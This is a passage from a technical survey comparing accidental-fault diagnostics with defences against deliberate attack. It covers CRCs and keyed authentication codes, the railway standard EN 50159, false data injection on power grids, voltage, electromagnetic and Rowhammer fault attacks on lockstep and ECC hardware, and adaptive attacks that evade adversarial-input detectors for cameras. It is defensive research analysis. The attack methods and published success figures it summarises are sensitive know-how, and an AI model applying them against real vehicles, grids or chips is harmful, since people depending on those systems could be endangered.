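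Some residual error figures are doubtful even for random faults. Srinivasan and colleagues credit a CRC with 90% to 99.99% diagnostic coverage in an on-chip network, and calculate $4.23 \times 10^{-23}$ undetected errors per hour, against a limit of $10^{-10}$. They stress that their failure rates are only illustrative, but the method has problems too. It assumes that bits flip independently, but their example concerns permanent hardware failures, and a broken wire can damage the same bit in every word. They also subtract the failures that the CRC catches before they estimate $p$, then apply the CRC again, which seems to count its coverage twice.

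Their formula also assumes that, for each number of flipped bits an $r$-bit CRC is not certain to catch, the CRC misses a fraction $2^{-r}$ of the patterns. For the 7-bit code at $p = 1\%$, this approximation gives 4.2 undetected errors per million messages, but the exact formula gives 6.8. The 2021 edition of IEC 61784-3 removed an approximate formula for CRCs partly because it could give optimistic results.

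### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code replaces the public rule for the check bits with one that depends on a secret key. The sender computes a $t$-bit tag from the message and the key. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares it with the one received.

With an ideal keyed code, the $t$-bit tag of each new message looks like a random draw from $2^t$ values to anyone without the key, even if they have seen earlier messages and their tags. One forgery attempt therefore succeeds with probability $2^{-t}$, whatever change the attacker makes.

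For one simple code, this result needs no unproven assumption. Let the key be two secret random elements $a$ and $b$ of a finite field with $2^t$ elements, and let the tag of message $m$ be

$$\tau = am + b.$$

An attacker who sees $m$ and $\tau$ learns how $a$ and $b$ are related, but every value of $a$ remains equally likely, because each has a matching $b$. To pass off a different message $m'$ with tag $\tau'$, the attacker needs

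$$\tau' - \tau = a(m' - m).$$

Exactly one of the $2^t$ possible values of $a$ satisfies this, so the forgery succeeds with probability $2^{-t}$. The tag changes in proportion to the message, much as CRC bits do. The keyed code resists forgery because the attacker doesn't know the proportion, not because its formula is more complicated.

This key can safely protect only one message, because two tags made with it would reveal $a$. Practical codes use a cipher or hash function to protect many messages with one key. Their security depends on nobody having an efficient way to break that function.

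A tag does have a blind region, because every false message has one tag that the receiver would accept. An attacker on the network can send that tag but has difficulty finding it, so a keyed code keeps the attacker from meeting the search condition from the previous section.

| | 32-bit CRC | Ideal 32-bit tag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a uniformly random error | about $2^{-32}$ | about $2^{-32}$ |
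| Chance of missing a single flipped bit | 0 | at most $2^{-32}$ |
| Attacker's chance of success at the first attempt | 100% | $2^{-32}$ |

The CRC's $2^{-32}$ is an average over error patterns, and the CRC either always catches or always misses any given pattern. The tag's probability comes from the random key, so the same limit holds for every pattern an attacker might choose. The worst-case coverage is therefore 0% for the CRC and $1 - 2^{-32}$ per attempt for the tag.

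The CRC is slightly better at catching small accidental errors, and the difference matters when codes are short. A 3-bit tag would miss about one in eight single-bit errors in the data, while the 7-bit code above misses none.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only while the key stays secret. An attacker who extracts it from a device can produce valid tags for any message, and if a whole fleet shares one key, a single stolen device is enough to forge messages to all the others. The cryptography must also be sound and correctly implemented in the product.

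A keyed code also needs a limit on forgery attempts. Over $n$ attempts against a $t$-bit tag, the chance of at least one success is at most about $n \times 2^{-t}$. If a receiver checks 1,000 forged messages a second, an attacker will get one past a 32-bit tag after about 50 days on average. With a 64-bit tag, it would take hundreds of millions of years. A receiver that shuts down after repeated failures can make a short tag last much longer. If it tolerates only one failure every six minutes, the average for a 32-bit tag rises to about 49,000 years. But an attacker can then stop the machine by sending invalid messages.

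Finally, the receiver must also check that a message is fresh. An attacker can record a genuine message with its tag and send it again later, so the tag should also cover a sequence number or a time stamp. Even then, the tag cannot reveal a message that never arrives, such as an emergency stop command that an attacker has deleted. The receiver needs a time-out to detect the missing message.

### The railway standard

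EN 50159 is the European standard for safety messages that railways send over networks not necessarily designed for safety. The Dutch standards institute NEN (2010) adopted its 2010 edition unchanged. That edition sorts networks into three categories:

- **Category 1** is a closed network that stays the same throughout its life, such as the short-range link between a beacon on the track and a train's antenna.
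- **Category 2** is a network that may change or is partly unknown, but that outsiders have a negligible chance of entering. An example is a railway's own wide-area network.
- **Category 3** is a network where unauthorised access is a real possibility. Radio systems and public networks usually belong here.

Messages in all three categories need a safety code, such as a CRC, that is separate from the network's own error checks. A note in the standard acknowledges that failures able to mimic the safety code "cannot adequately be detected". Its solution is to make the code more complex than the expected failures. Engineers may then assume that broken hardware won't produce a valid code by accident. This assumption is reasonable for hardware, but an attacker can calculate the right check bits.

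The 2010 edition therefore requires cryptography for Category 3. The designer can use a safety code that is itself cryptographic, encrypt the message after adding the safety code, or add a separate cryptographic code. The safety case must justify the length, storage and renewal of the keys. It must also describe an attacker's likely motives, money and technical means, and allow for changes in these over the system's life.

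This edition also describes attacks that cryptography alone does not stop, such as copying a message that allows 250 km/h and replaying it while the train is on a slow section. Its table of defences lists cryptography against corrupted messages and impersonation, sequence numbers or time stamps against repetition, and time stamps or time-outs against delay.

A new edition, *EN 50159:2026* (2026), keeps the three categories but leaves more detail to other standards. It defines the interface to the applicable cybersecurity standards where the risk of unauthorised access is not negligible. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists it as valid from 1 September 2026.

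According to the January 2025 draft, *Railway Applications* (2025), Category 3 messages still need protection against unauthorised access, but the specific requirements are outside the standard's scope. The draft's guidance does cover the choice of cryptographic algorithms. Its scope referred to cybersecurity standards only where the risk of access was "not tolerable", whereas the final edition does so where the risk is "not negligible". The final rule is stricter because a risk can be tolerable without being negligible.

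### Combining a CRC with encryption

Encrypting a message after adding a CRC, one of the options in the 2010 edition, does not always stop the attack. A stream cipher encrypts a message by adding a secret string of random-looking bits to it. If an attacker adds 0001011 to the encrypted message, the decrypted message changes by the same pattern and still passes the CRC check. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original message. WEP, the first security protocol for Wi-Fi, combined a stream cipher with a 32-bit CRC, and Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in 2001 that attackers could alter its messages in this way.

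The 2025 railway draft notes that encryption does not protect against data corruption. In *Error Oracle Attacks on CBC Mode*, Mitchell (2005) recommends that, wherever possible, systems use authenticated encryption, which also protects a message against changes. In *Towards secure fieldbus communication*, Wieczorek, Krauß and colleagues (2012) propose a protocol for factory networks that combines a stream cipher with a message authentication code and checks that messages are fresh. They built a first version for the EtherCAT network to measure the protocol's speed.

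Adding cryptography can invalidate the safety calculation, though. With many block ciphers, one flipped bit in the encrypted message turns a whole block into random-looking bits after decryption. The CRC then has to detect errors very different from the independent bit flips that the usual model assumes.

Schiller and Wieczorek (2020), in *Safety-Analyse für Security-geschützte Kommunikation*, point out that cryptographic methods help detect random errors, although they were not designed to. These methods also change the models behind the safety figures. Engineers can either choose cryptography that leaves the model intact or adapt the model. Schiller and Wieczorek prefer to adapt it, because safety engineers can then treat the cryptography as part of the black channel.

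A stream cipher leaves the model intact because each flipped bit in the encrypted message flips exactly one bit in the decrypted message. The same property lets an attacker add a codeword, so a stream cipher also needs an authentication code.

In *Enhancement of safety communication model*, Schiller, Judd and colleagues (2022) present an adapted model combining independent bit flips with faults that replace a whole segment of the message with uniformly random bits. If such a segment is at least $r$ bits long, an $r$-bit CRC misses the error with probability $2^{-r}$. Their upper limit for missed errors is a weighted sum of the figures for the two kinds of fault, so engineers can keep the existing method of calculation. A 2024 amendment to IEC 61784-3 also discusses a model in which a single fault affects several neighbouring bits.

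It therefore makes sense to use both. The CRC's residual error probability still applies to accidental faults, including faults in the encryption equipment, while the authentication code and its key protect against attackers.

### Codes against chosen errors

A shared key is not always practical. A chip might need to protect a value in its own memory from someone who can flip chosen bits with a laser but can't read them. Algebraic manipulation detection codes, which Cramer, Dodis and colleagues introduced in 2008, suit this situation. They use a fresh random number, not a permanent key, each time the chip stores a value.

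In a simple version, the value $s$ is an element of a field with $q = 2^t$ elements. The chip draws a random $x$ from the same field and stores

$$(s,\; x,\; x^3 + sx).$$

When it reads the value back, it checks that the third part matches the other two. Suppose an attacker adds $\Delta_s$, $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_f$ to the three parts, with $\Delta_s$ not zero. The change goes unnoticed only if

$$(x+\Delta_x)^3 + (s+\Delta_s)(x+\Delta_x) = x^3 + sx + \Delta_f.$$

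The $x^3$ terms cancel, leaving an equation in $x$ of degree one or two, which at most two values of $x$ can satisfy. The attacker must choose the changes without knowing $x$, so they succeed with probability at most $2/q$. For 32-bit values this bound is $2^{-31}$, and it holds for every $s$ and every chosen change.

The code triples the storage and makes strong assumptions about the attacker. Someone who can read $x$ can calculate a change that passes, and so can someone who can overwrite all three parts with their own values. The code is therefore unsuitable on its own for a network that attackers can read and write to.

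### The same weakness in plausibility checks

Many systems check measurements against each other instead of using check bits. A power grid has more meters than it needs, so its control centre can test whether the readings are consistent. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that this test has the same weakness as a CRC.

In the usual linear approximation, the readings $z$ depend on the state of the grid $x$ through a known matrix $H$, plus some noise:

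$$z = Hx + \text{noise}.$$

The control centre computes the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, giving accurate meters more weight. It then calculates the residual $z - H\hat{x}$ and raises an alarm if it is too large. A single broken meter usually gives a reading that is inconsistent with the others, which produces a large residual.

Now suppose an attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change to the state that they want the control centre to believe. The best estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

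$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The residual does not change, so a stricter alarm threshold doesn't help. The vectors $Hc$ correspond to the codewords of a CRC.

In a made-up example, three meters measure $x_1$, $x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$, and they read 5, 3 and 2. If a fault changes the 5 to 7, the readings no longer agree. An attacker who controls the meters for $x_1$ and the difference can change the readings to 7, 3 and 4, which do agree.

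The attacker has to know $H$ and control the right meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that with $m$ meters and $n$ unknown quantities, controlling any $m - n + 1$ meters (two in this example) is always enough for some undetectable attack. The defender can rule out such attacks by securing a set of meters that determines the whole state. If the attacker cannot change the readings for $x_1$ and $x_2$, $c$ must be zero.

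### Genuine messages about false scenes

An authentication code can secure a meter's readings only from the point where the meter computes the tag. If someone tampers with the sensing part, the meter will put a valid tag on a false reading. Similarly, the 2025 railway draft states that meeting its requirements does not protect against misuse by authorised people or devices, and that the safety case must deal with such misuse separately.

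The problem is worse for the braking camera. The camera can authenticate every image, so the car can verify that it came from the right camera, is recent and was not altered in transit. These checks still pass when an attacker leaves a specially shaped object on the road, because the image accurately shows what was in front of the camera. The model still fails to detect an obstacle.

The codes in this section work because the sender prepares the message before the attacker can alter it, and can include a tag or a random number for the receiver to check. Nobody prepares a road scene this way, so an input detector has to judge an image by how it looks, without any secret that separates ordinary scenes from adversarial ones.

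## Have certified hardware safety mechanisms withstood deliberate faults?

Coverage figures for the diagnostics inside a car's microcontroller have much better evidence behind them than those for input detectors. But most of these diagnostics, like a CRC, follow fixed rules and contain no secret. Researchers have attacked them with voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and chosen patterns of memory access. The diagnostics catch many of the resulting faults, but attackers have repeatedly got past them.

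### Lockstep, parity and error-correcting memory

A lockstep processor misses a fault in its two cores only if both make the same error, most likely because of something they share. Electronic Specifier's *Safety critical MCUs what if things go wrong* points out that two cores on the same chip may not be fully independent. Designers therefore run the second core slightly behind the first. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) explains that the cores are then never in the same state, so a disturbance that hits both at once causes different errors, which are revealed when their outputs are compared.

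Memory needs other checks. A parity bit makes the number of 1s in each word even. It reveals any odd number of flipped bits and misses any even number. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores several check bits with each word, and the usual kind corrects one flipped bit and detects two. This works because any two valid words differ in at least four bits:

- After one flip, the correct word is still the closest valid word, so the memory controller can restore it.
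- After two flips, no valid word is only one flip away, so the controller reports an error.
- After three flips, the result may be one bit away from a *wrong* valid word. The controller then "corrects" the fourth bit and delivers false data without an alarm.

The high ratings of these mechanisms depend on faults being rare and mostly unrelated. If each bit of a 136-bit word flipped independently with a probability of one in a billion before the next read, words with one flip would outnumber words with three by about 300 trillion to one. This estimate is too optimistic because real particles can upset neighbouring bits together, but the argument for ECC uses the same reasoning.

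Fault injection often tests only a statistical sample of the possible faults, because simulating them all would take too long. Formal tools can prove 100% coverage for a simple part that a safety mechanism fully protects, according to *Automated Safety Verification*. The results of both methods apply only to the kinds of fault that the engineers modeled.

### How an induced fault differs

A voltage attack briefly disturbs the chip's power supply, while an electromagnetic attack fires a pulse from a small coil above the chip. Either can make the processor read a wrong value or skip an instruction. The survey *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) describes how the attacker controls the place, time and strength of the disturbance.

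An attacker can time a fault to disturb only the instruction that checks a password, whereas a stray neutron strikes at a random time. If the fault has no effect, the attacker can restart the chip and try a slightly different setting, thousands of times if necessary. A supply voltage glitch can also reach both lockstep cores and the comparator at once, so the faults it causes are correlated.

The delay between the cores makes it much harder to change a result unnoticed, because an attacker would need to know the delay and make exactly the same change to the second core that many clock cycles after the first. Antmicro's *Dual-core Lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026), which describes an open-source processor, presents the delay as a security feature. But the delay is constant, so an attacker could work out the timing by experimenting on a copy of the chip.

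An attacker may not need to inject faults into both cores. *SYNFI* (2022) analysed OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with lockstep cores, before manufacture. The analysis assumed that an attacker had already flipped a bit in the main core's instruction address. The comparator detected the mismatch, but one further fault in the error detection circuit could suppress the alarm.

### Two microcontrollers rated for ASIL D

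In 2017 Wiersma and Pareja tested two modern microcontrollers with the highest automotive safety rating, ASIL D. According to the abstract of their conference talk, *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security* (listed on InfoconDB), they did so because people commonly thought that lockstep would also prevent fault injection, although the ASIL D requirements do not mention security.

Wiersma and Pareja used one test set-up to study how the chips respond to glitches and a more realistic one to attack the debugging interfaces, through which an outsider might read a chip's software. Each set-up took about a week to prepare. Once an attacker has found the best glitch settings, the attack takes less than an hour to repeat. According to a later summary in *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems*, lockstep failed to detect power glitches that made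 the processor skip instructions.

A comparator can miss a skipped instruction if the fault occurs before the two cores receive their inputs. If a glitch corrupts an instruction on its way from memory, both cores may execute the same wrong instruction and their outputs will agree. Error-correcting codes on the path from memory can detect some of these errors.

Wiersma and Pareja conclude that the safety mechanisms do not protect adequately against fault injection and that the chips need additional countermeasures. This is consistent with the ASIL D rating, which concerns safety rather than resistance to attack. The mechanisms can still detect some attacks. Tiny variations in timing and voltage change the effect of a glitch, so the same setting may trigger an alarm on one attempt and succeed on the next. The probability of detecting an attack can therefore be anywhere from zero to the certified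 figure, or higher if the attack is clumsy.

As in the braking example, repeated attempts can defeat partial detection. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip stops 99.9% of glitches and the attacker makes one attempt per second. The chance of at least one success within an hour is

$$1 - 0.999^{3600} \approx 97\%.$$

If an alarm goes off during an attack on a workbench, the attacker only has to restart the chip. Wiersma and Pareja add that physical access to one chip can also put other cars at risk, because an attacker can use the software or keys taken from it to prepare a remote attack.

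### Attacks on parts from production cars

*Fuzzy Fault Injection Attacks Against Secure Automotive Bootloaders* (Pozzobon, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on Volkswagen and BMW gateway units, which pass messages between a car's internal networks. Leaked repair-shop tools let an attacker write unsigned software into a unit's memory, but the unit then checks the signature and should refuse to run the software.

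Pozzobon and colleagues mounted a coil on a computer-controlled milling machine, which could position it to within 0.01 mm. They fired a pulse while the unit processed a message, to try to make the processor jump to the unsigned code. A genetic algorithm searched for good settings by combining those that had come closest to working. The attack worked on both manufacturers' units and needed no changes to their hardware.

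To see how much the search algorithm helped, they also tried random settings on the Volkswagen unit. Only 9 of 10,256,642 attempts produced the desired jump, about one in 1.1 million. Even at that rate, an attacker making one attempt per second would wait only about 13 days on average for the first success, and could then concentrate on settings close to the one that worked.

Many pulses had no effect and gave the unit nothing to detect, so the ratio isn't a coverage figure. Some pulses caused an error that the processor detected, and the unit then reset. Others corrupted the unit's reply undetected. Pulses over the most sensitive spot reset the chip 90% of the time. The experiment tested the whole unit, so it doesn't show how well lockstep or any other single mechanism performed.

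These attacks aimed to take control of a unit's software, but induced faults may also create a hazard directly. In *BAM BAM!! On reliability of EMFI for in-situ automotive ECU attacks*, O'Flynn moved an electromagnetic attack on a 2019 engine controller from the laboratory to conditions like a garage bench. In other bench work, electromagnetic pulses appeared to make a controller open the throttle without anyone pressing the pedal. *EMFI-Triggered Software Faults* (O'Flynn, 2025) followed up that work on a running car.

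### Induced errors in error-correcting memory

An attacker can disturb some memory using software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge and their bits flip. Modern memory chips detect rows that are accessed unusually often and refresh the neighbours before their bits flip. Attackers get around this by also accessing decoy rows, which draws the refreshes away from the target. Error-correcting code (ECC) should then correct or report any flips that result.

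Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, carried out the first complete Rowhammer attack on servers with DDR4 memory and ECC switched on. With ECC off, they flipped bits in all 30 memory modules they examined from one manufacturer using special test equipment, and in 24 of them using a server. They then worked out the error-correcting code in two generations of Intel processor and found that four flipped bits could pass undetected and two were often enough to cause a wrong correction.

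Two flips can be enough because this code is also designed to repair the failure of a whole memory chip, which may affect several bits. When the stored word differs from another valid word by four bits, an attacker can flip two of them. If the other two share a chip, the controller may treat that chip as faulty and flip them too, producing the wrong word. Kamadan and colleagues produced such errors within about 2.5 hours without crashing the server. They used the errors to alter a stored public key, so that the server accepted messages not signed with the original key. Intel considered the issue out of scope.

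ECC might still expose the attacker's preparations. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that searching for usable bits causes detectable errors. Kamadan and colleagues found a way to search without causing crashes, the most obvious sign, but corrected errors might still appear in a log.

Newer memory is still vulnerable. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports an attack on DDR5 called Phoenix. Tripling the refresh rate stopped it on the researchers' test systems, but owners cannot update the chips.

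Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, attacked the memory of four Nvidia graphics processors. Earlier attacks on such processors had caused so few flips that ECC was enough to stop them, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence. Lin and colleagues accessed the target's neighbours far more often than the decoys and caused up to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the best earlier attack. They first measured the flips with ECC off. Their published counts imply the following totals for the memory they tested:

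| Flipped bits in a 16-byte word | Words affected | What ECC would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 187,800 | Correct the error |
| 2 | 387 | Detect the error |
| 3 | 2 | Miss it |

ECC would therefore have handled 99.999% of the damaged words, well inside the high band for diagnostic coverage. The attackers did not have to arrange the flips, because the same number landing at random would have produced about 330 words with two flips, close to the 387 observed. The attack caused one three-bit error for about every 94,000 single-bit errors, compared with one for every 300 trillion in the earlier example, mainly because it made flips so much more common.

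With ECC on, one of the four processors had about one detected but uncorrectable error per hour. Each detection made the processor unusable until a reset, so an attacker could keep it out of service by triggering these errors repeatedly. Three-bit errors also occurred and corrupted data without being detected. When an error was detected, the processor kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator rights in this way. Errors detected too late to prevent harm should not count towards diagnostic coverage.

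The servers and graphics processors in these studies are not certified automotive parts. Electronic Specifier describes a similar code in the TMS570, a safety microcontroller, that corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Rowhammer does not carry over directly to a microcontroller's internal memory, which stores bits differently, but the code has the same limit, so anyone who can flip three bits in one word by any method may get past it.

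### Faults in the detector itself

An attacker can also damage the detector. A hardware malware detector counts events inside a processor, and a small classifier uses the counts to decide whether a program is malicious. *Silent Blindness* simulated single faults in such classifiers, holding a decision at one value or flipping a bit in a stored number. A fault counted as critical if it reduced the share of malware detected by at least five percentage points.

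The main comparison used 128 designs. On average, 14.3% of faults were critical in function-based detectors, which mostly add up weighted measurements, and 5.7% were critical in tree-based detectors, which work through a series of comparisons. A function-based detector has fewer places for an attacker to target, but a fault in any one of them is more likely to be critical.

Both percentages treat every fault as equally likely, but an attacker would choose the worst one. In one tree-based detector, only 3.9% of the 3,910 possible faults were critical, but the worst of them reduced detection from 97.0% to 36.9%. In one function-based detector, a single flipped bit reduced detection to zero.

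Defending against attacks should involve protecting different parts than defending against random wear. Reducing the average damage from wear means protecting the parts whose faults do the most harm in total, but the worst case under attack depends on the single most harmful fault. In the tree-based example, protecting 16 of 115 parts would reduce the largest loss from 60.1 percentage points to 3.3. This estimate assumes perfect protection and at most one fault, and nobody has tested it on a physical chip.

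Combining ten detectors with equal votes removed nearly all critical single faults, because one faulty detector could not change the majority. An attacker who can place several faults might still change it.

The same concern applies to a detector that checks camera input, because it also runs on a chip and depends on stored numbers. Its coverage figure assumes the detector is intact. An attacker who can flip bits in the detector's memory may not need to find an image it misses.

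### Stating what a fault attacker can do

Security engineers make protection claims precise by stating a fault attacker model, which specifies which parts of the chip the attacker can disturb, what kind of change they can cause, how many faults they can place in one run and how accurately they can time them. For example, a model might allow one flipped bit in any register in any clock cycle, or one skipped instruction.

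The engineers then check whether any fault in the model changes the result without raising an alarm. If a fault can occur at $N$ combinations of place and time, there are $N$ single faults but $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. A circuit with 10,000 bits that runs for 1,000 cycles has 10 million single bit flips and about 50 trillion pairs. Simulating every pair is infeasible, so engineers look for proofs that cover many cases at once.

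*Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, claims the first demonstration that a processor and its boot code are robust to fault injection. CEA-List developed the method with Graz University of Technology. The result justifies a claim of 100% worst-case coverage, but only for that processor and boot code and a single injected fault.

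The proof does not cover a second fault, such as the one that could suppress OpenTitan's alarm, or kinds of fault outside the model. A countermeasure against one kind of fault can also make a chip more vulnerable to another. Whether real attackers stay within the model depends on their equipment and has to be tested on physical chips. Wiersma and Pareja needed a week to prepare their attack and an hour to repeat it. Those times are more useful here than a detection percentage, which would depend heavily on how well the testers had tuned their glitches.

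## How do machine learning input detectors perform against an attacker who knows them?

An attacker with a copy of a camera's input detector can use an ordinary computer to search for images it misses, without a coil or voltage glitch, and can test each candidate as often as they like. Researchers have run such searches against published detectors since at least 2017. Detectors that caught nearly every attack in their designers' tests have usually caught very few attacks designed to evade them, though there are exceptions.

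### A second condition for the attacker

Without a detector, the attacker wants an image $x'$ that differs from the original $x$ by no more than a permitted amount and makes the model give a wrong answer. A detector adds a second condition. If $s(x')$ is its suspicion score and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, the attacker also needs

$$s(x') < \tau .$$

The detector helps only if no image meets both conditions, or if such images are too hard to find. The model and the detector usually work from the same pixels, which the attacker controls. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour photo contains 3,072 adjustable numbers, so meeting one condition tends to leave plenty of freedom to meet the other. The attacker on the power grid was in a similar position, because one set of readings determined both the estimate and the alarm.

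Against most detectors, an attacker can also search much faster than by trial and error. Engineers train a neural network by calculating the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each number inside the network would make its output better or worse. The same calculation works for the pixels of an image, so an attacker can find out how each pixel affects both the model's answer and the alarm score. They can then change the image in many small steps that push the answer towards an error while keeping the score low.

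Some detectors have no usable gradient because they contain a yes-or-no step or draw random numbers. The blind region remains, but to find it the attacker has to approximate that part of the detector with a smoother function, or try variations of an input and see which ones raise an alarm. When such a detector survives a test, it is often unclear whether it has no blind region within the attacker's reach or the search failed to find one.

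### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used two standard collections of small images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photos of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. They measured how much they had to change each image, without setting a fixed limit, and looked at whether a person would notice.

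None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with full access. Five made the model no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple images. Six did much worse than their designers believed even against an attacker unaware of them, because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One of these six used the activity of the model's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. To evade it with full access, they had to change the images 34% more than for the undefended model, but the changes were still too small to see.

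Another detector worked on MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels along the border are almost always zero. Ordinary attacks changed these pixels, and the detector picked up the change. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, it failed to distinguish attacked images from genuine ones.

The hardest detector to beat ran the model many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied. With less than 1% false alarms, it had caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST. When the attacker ignored the detector, it also caught 75% of stronger attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to adapt to it. They then looked for images that would fool many random versions of the model at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than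 for the undefended model, but they remained invisible. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported a 60% detection rate against an attacker with full access.

### Retraining against the attack

One response is to train the detector on the attacks it missed. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tried this in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, using a detection method that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had published the same year. The method adds random noise to an image and measures how the model's score for each class changes. On an attacked image, noise tends to raise the score of the true class again, as if it partly undid the attack. Roth and colleagues reported that the method detected 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

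Hosseini and colleagues looked for attacked images whose scores, with and without noise, resembled those of ordinary images. They also built their own detector, a small neural network that read the same scores, and trained it on the new attacks. They then alternated attack and retraining for 25 rounds, each with 1,000 new attacked images and 1,000 ordinary ones. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false alarm rate, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255 (about 3% of its range).

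| Detector | Earlier attack | Attack designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Original noise test | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| Small network reading the same scores | 100% | 1.6% |
| The network, trained on the new attack | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| The network, after 25 rounds of retraining | 83.1% | 2.9% |

After retraining, the network caught 83.1% of the attacks that had beaten the original test, but only 2.9% of the attacks aimed at its final version. An alarm that went off at random for 5% of all images would have caught more of the latter, and the detector rated those attacked images as more ordinary than unattacked ones.

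Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of a model's output scores cannot be used to detect attacks. Their experiment supports this for detectors that use only those scores, although it covers just one model and one dataset. It doesn't rule out retraining a detector that uses the whole image, which has since worked somewhat better.

### A detector that reported 85%

The most interesting counterexample is a detector from *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023), built for networks that process an image in a long series of small steps. It records the size and direction of the change at each step. An attacked image has to leave the path of its true class and join that of another, which should make its changes unusual. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, uses these records to flag attacked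 images. Karkar and colleagues also trained the image model to change ordinary images as little as possible, so that attacked ones would stand out.

Karkar and colleagues tested a detector on CIFAR-10 images that fooled a model. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, it caught almost all of these images, with about 3% false alarms for one strong attack. They then tried two adaptive attacks. The first, which used only whether an alarm went off, made 16.5% of the detected images undetectable on an ordinary model and 6.8% on a specially trained one. The second used knowledge of the detector's measurements and succeeded for 14% of detected images on the specially trained model. They conclude that detection falls to "85% at worst", but their figures imply a fall to about 82% on the ordinary model. The attacks favoured small changes to the images, with no stated limit on their size.

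This is far better than 2.9%, and the failure of other detectors is no reason to dismiss it. But Karkar and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. A random forest has no gradient, so they had to attack the model and the detector separately or use a general-purpose search with a limited number of attempts. They expect that an attack designed for random forests would probably do better, and such attacks already existed. On the other hand, they didn't test their strongest version, which combines two forests and should be harder to evade.

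Another of their results suggests that the search was weak. They also ran the attack that observes only alarms against an older detector, which measures how far the model's inner activity lies from what is normal for the predicted class (the Mahalanobis distance). The attack evaded that detector for only 25.7% of the detected images. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked a simplified version of the same detector using the detector's own score, and the detector caught nothing on CIFAR-10 at 5% false alarms. This shows how much a detection rate can depend on the attack, though the models and set-ups differ, so it doesn't show that the 2023 detector would also fall to zero.

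Even if the 85% is accurate, it is an average over starting images, not worst-case coverage. The attacker got through on about one in seven images, so someone who can choose the starting image would soon find one that works.

### How to judge such claims

Any attack test gives only an upper limit on worst-case coverage. If detection is still 85% under the best attack so far, the true worst case is 85% or lower, and a failed attack gives little evidence of how much lower. The quality of the attack therefore matters more than the detection rate.

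A strong attack improves an image over many steps and has enough attempts to finish. Carlini and Wagner advise against relying on one-step attacks, since most detectors that caught those failed against stronger attacks. Testers can check an attack by raising the amount of change it is allowed. An attacker who may redraw the image completely should always succeed, so if detection stays high however much change is allowed, the attack has probably missed images that would evade the detector.

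The attack also has to fit the defence. Roth and colleagues suggested that an attacker who knew about their noise test would add noise while searching. At the noise level used in the table, and with a 5% false alarm rate, the detector still caught 48.8% of these attacks. It caught only 2.2% when the attacker, who also knew how the detector worked, imitated ordinary scores. *HALO* (2025), a study of out-of-distribution detectors, similarly warns that its own results could overstate the robustness of a distance-based detector, because its attack targeted the model's confidence and did not suit that detector.

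Independent re-evaluation is so valuable because designers have limited time and little incentive to break their own detectors. It also takes considerable work. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because those came without published code. Practice has since improved, and some designers now include adaptive attacks from the start. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), for example, used four attacks that targeted the model and the detector together. Such testing is a good reason to take a new detector seriously, but the attacks are still chosen by the detector's designers.

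The choice of measure can also hide a failure. Many papers report the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. In one test in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a more intense attack lowered the AUC by only 6.72% but doubled the false alarm rate at 95% detection. For a braking camera, the false alarm rate matters more. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. At that rate, a camera that delivers 30 images a second would still produce a false alarm about every three seconds.

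Some papers instead report how often the whole system avoids an undetected error. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) defines the joint success rate as the share of images, among those the model originally got right, for which the attack both fools the model and evades the detector. It calls the remainder robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is a sensible measure of the system, but it is easy to mistake for coverage. Suppose an attack fools the model on 30 of 100 images and the detector catches 3 of those. Robust accuracy is 73%, but the detector's coverage of dangerous errors is only 10%.

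With the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* set to a 5% false alarm rate, robust accuracy was 21% to 23% under an attack with full access. An added component raised this to about 93%. The evaluation is more careful than most because it includes two ways of balancing the attacker's two goals and an attack that needs no gradients, but the gradient-free attack tested only the path to the model's answer. The increase could mean that the component works or that the attacks couldn't optimise through it, and an outside team would be better placed to tell which.

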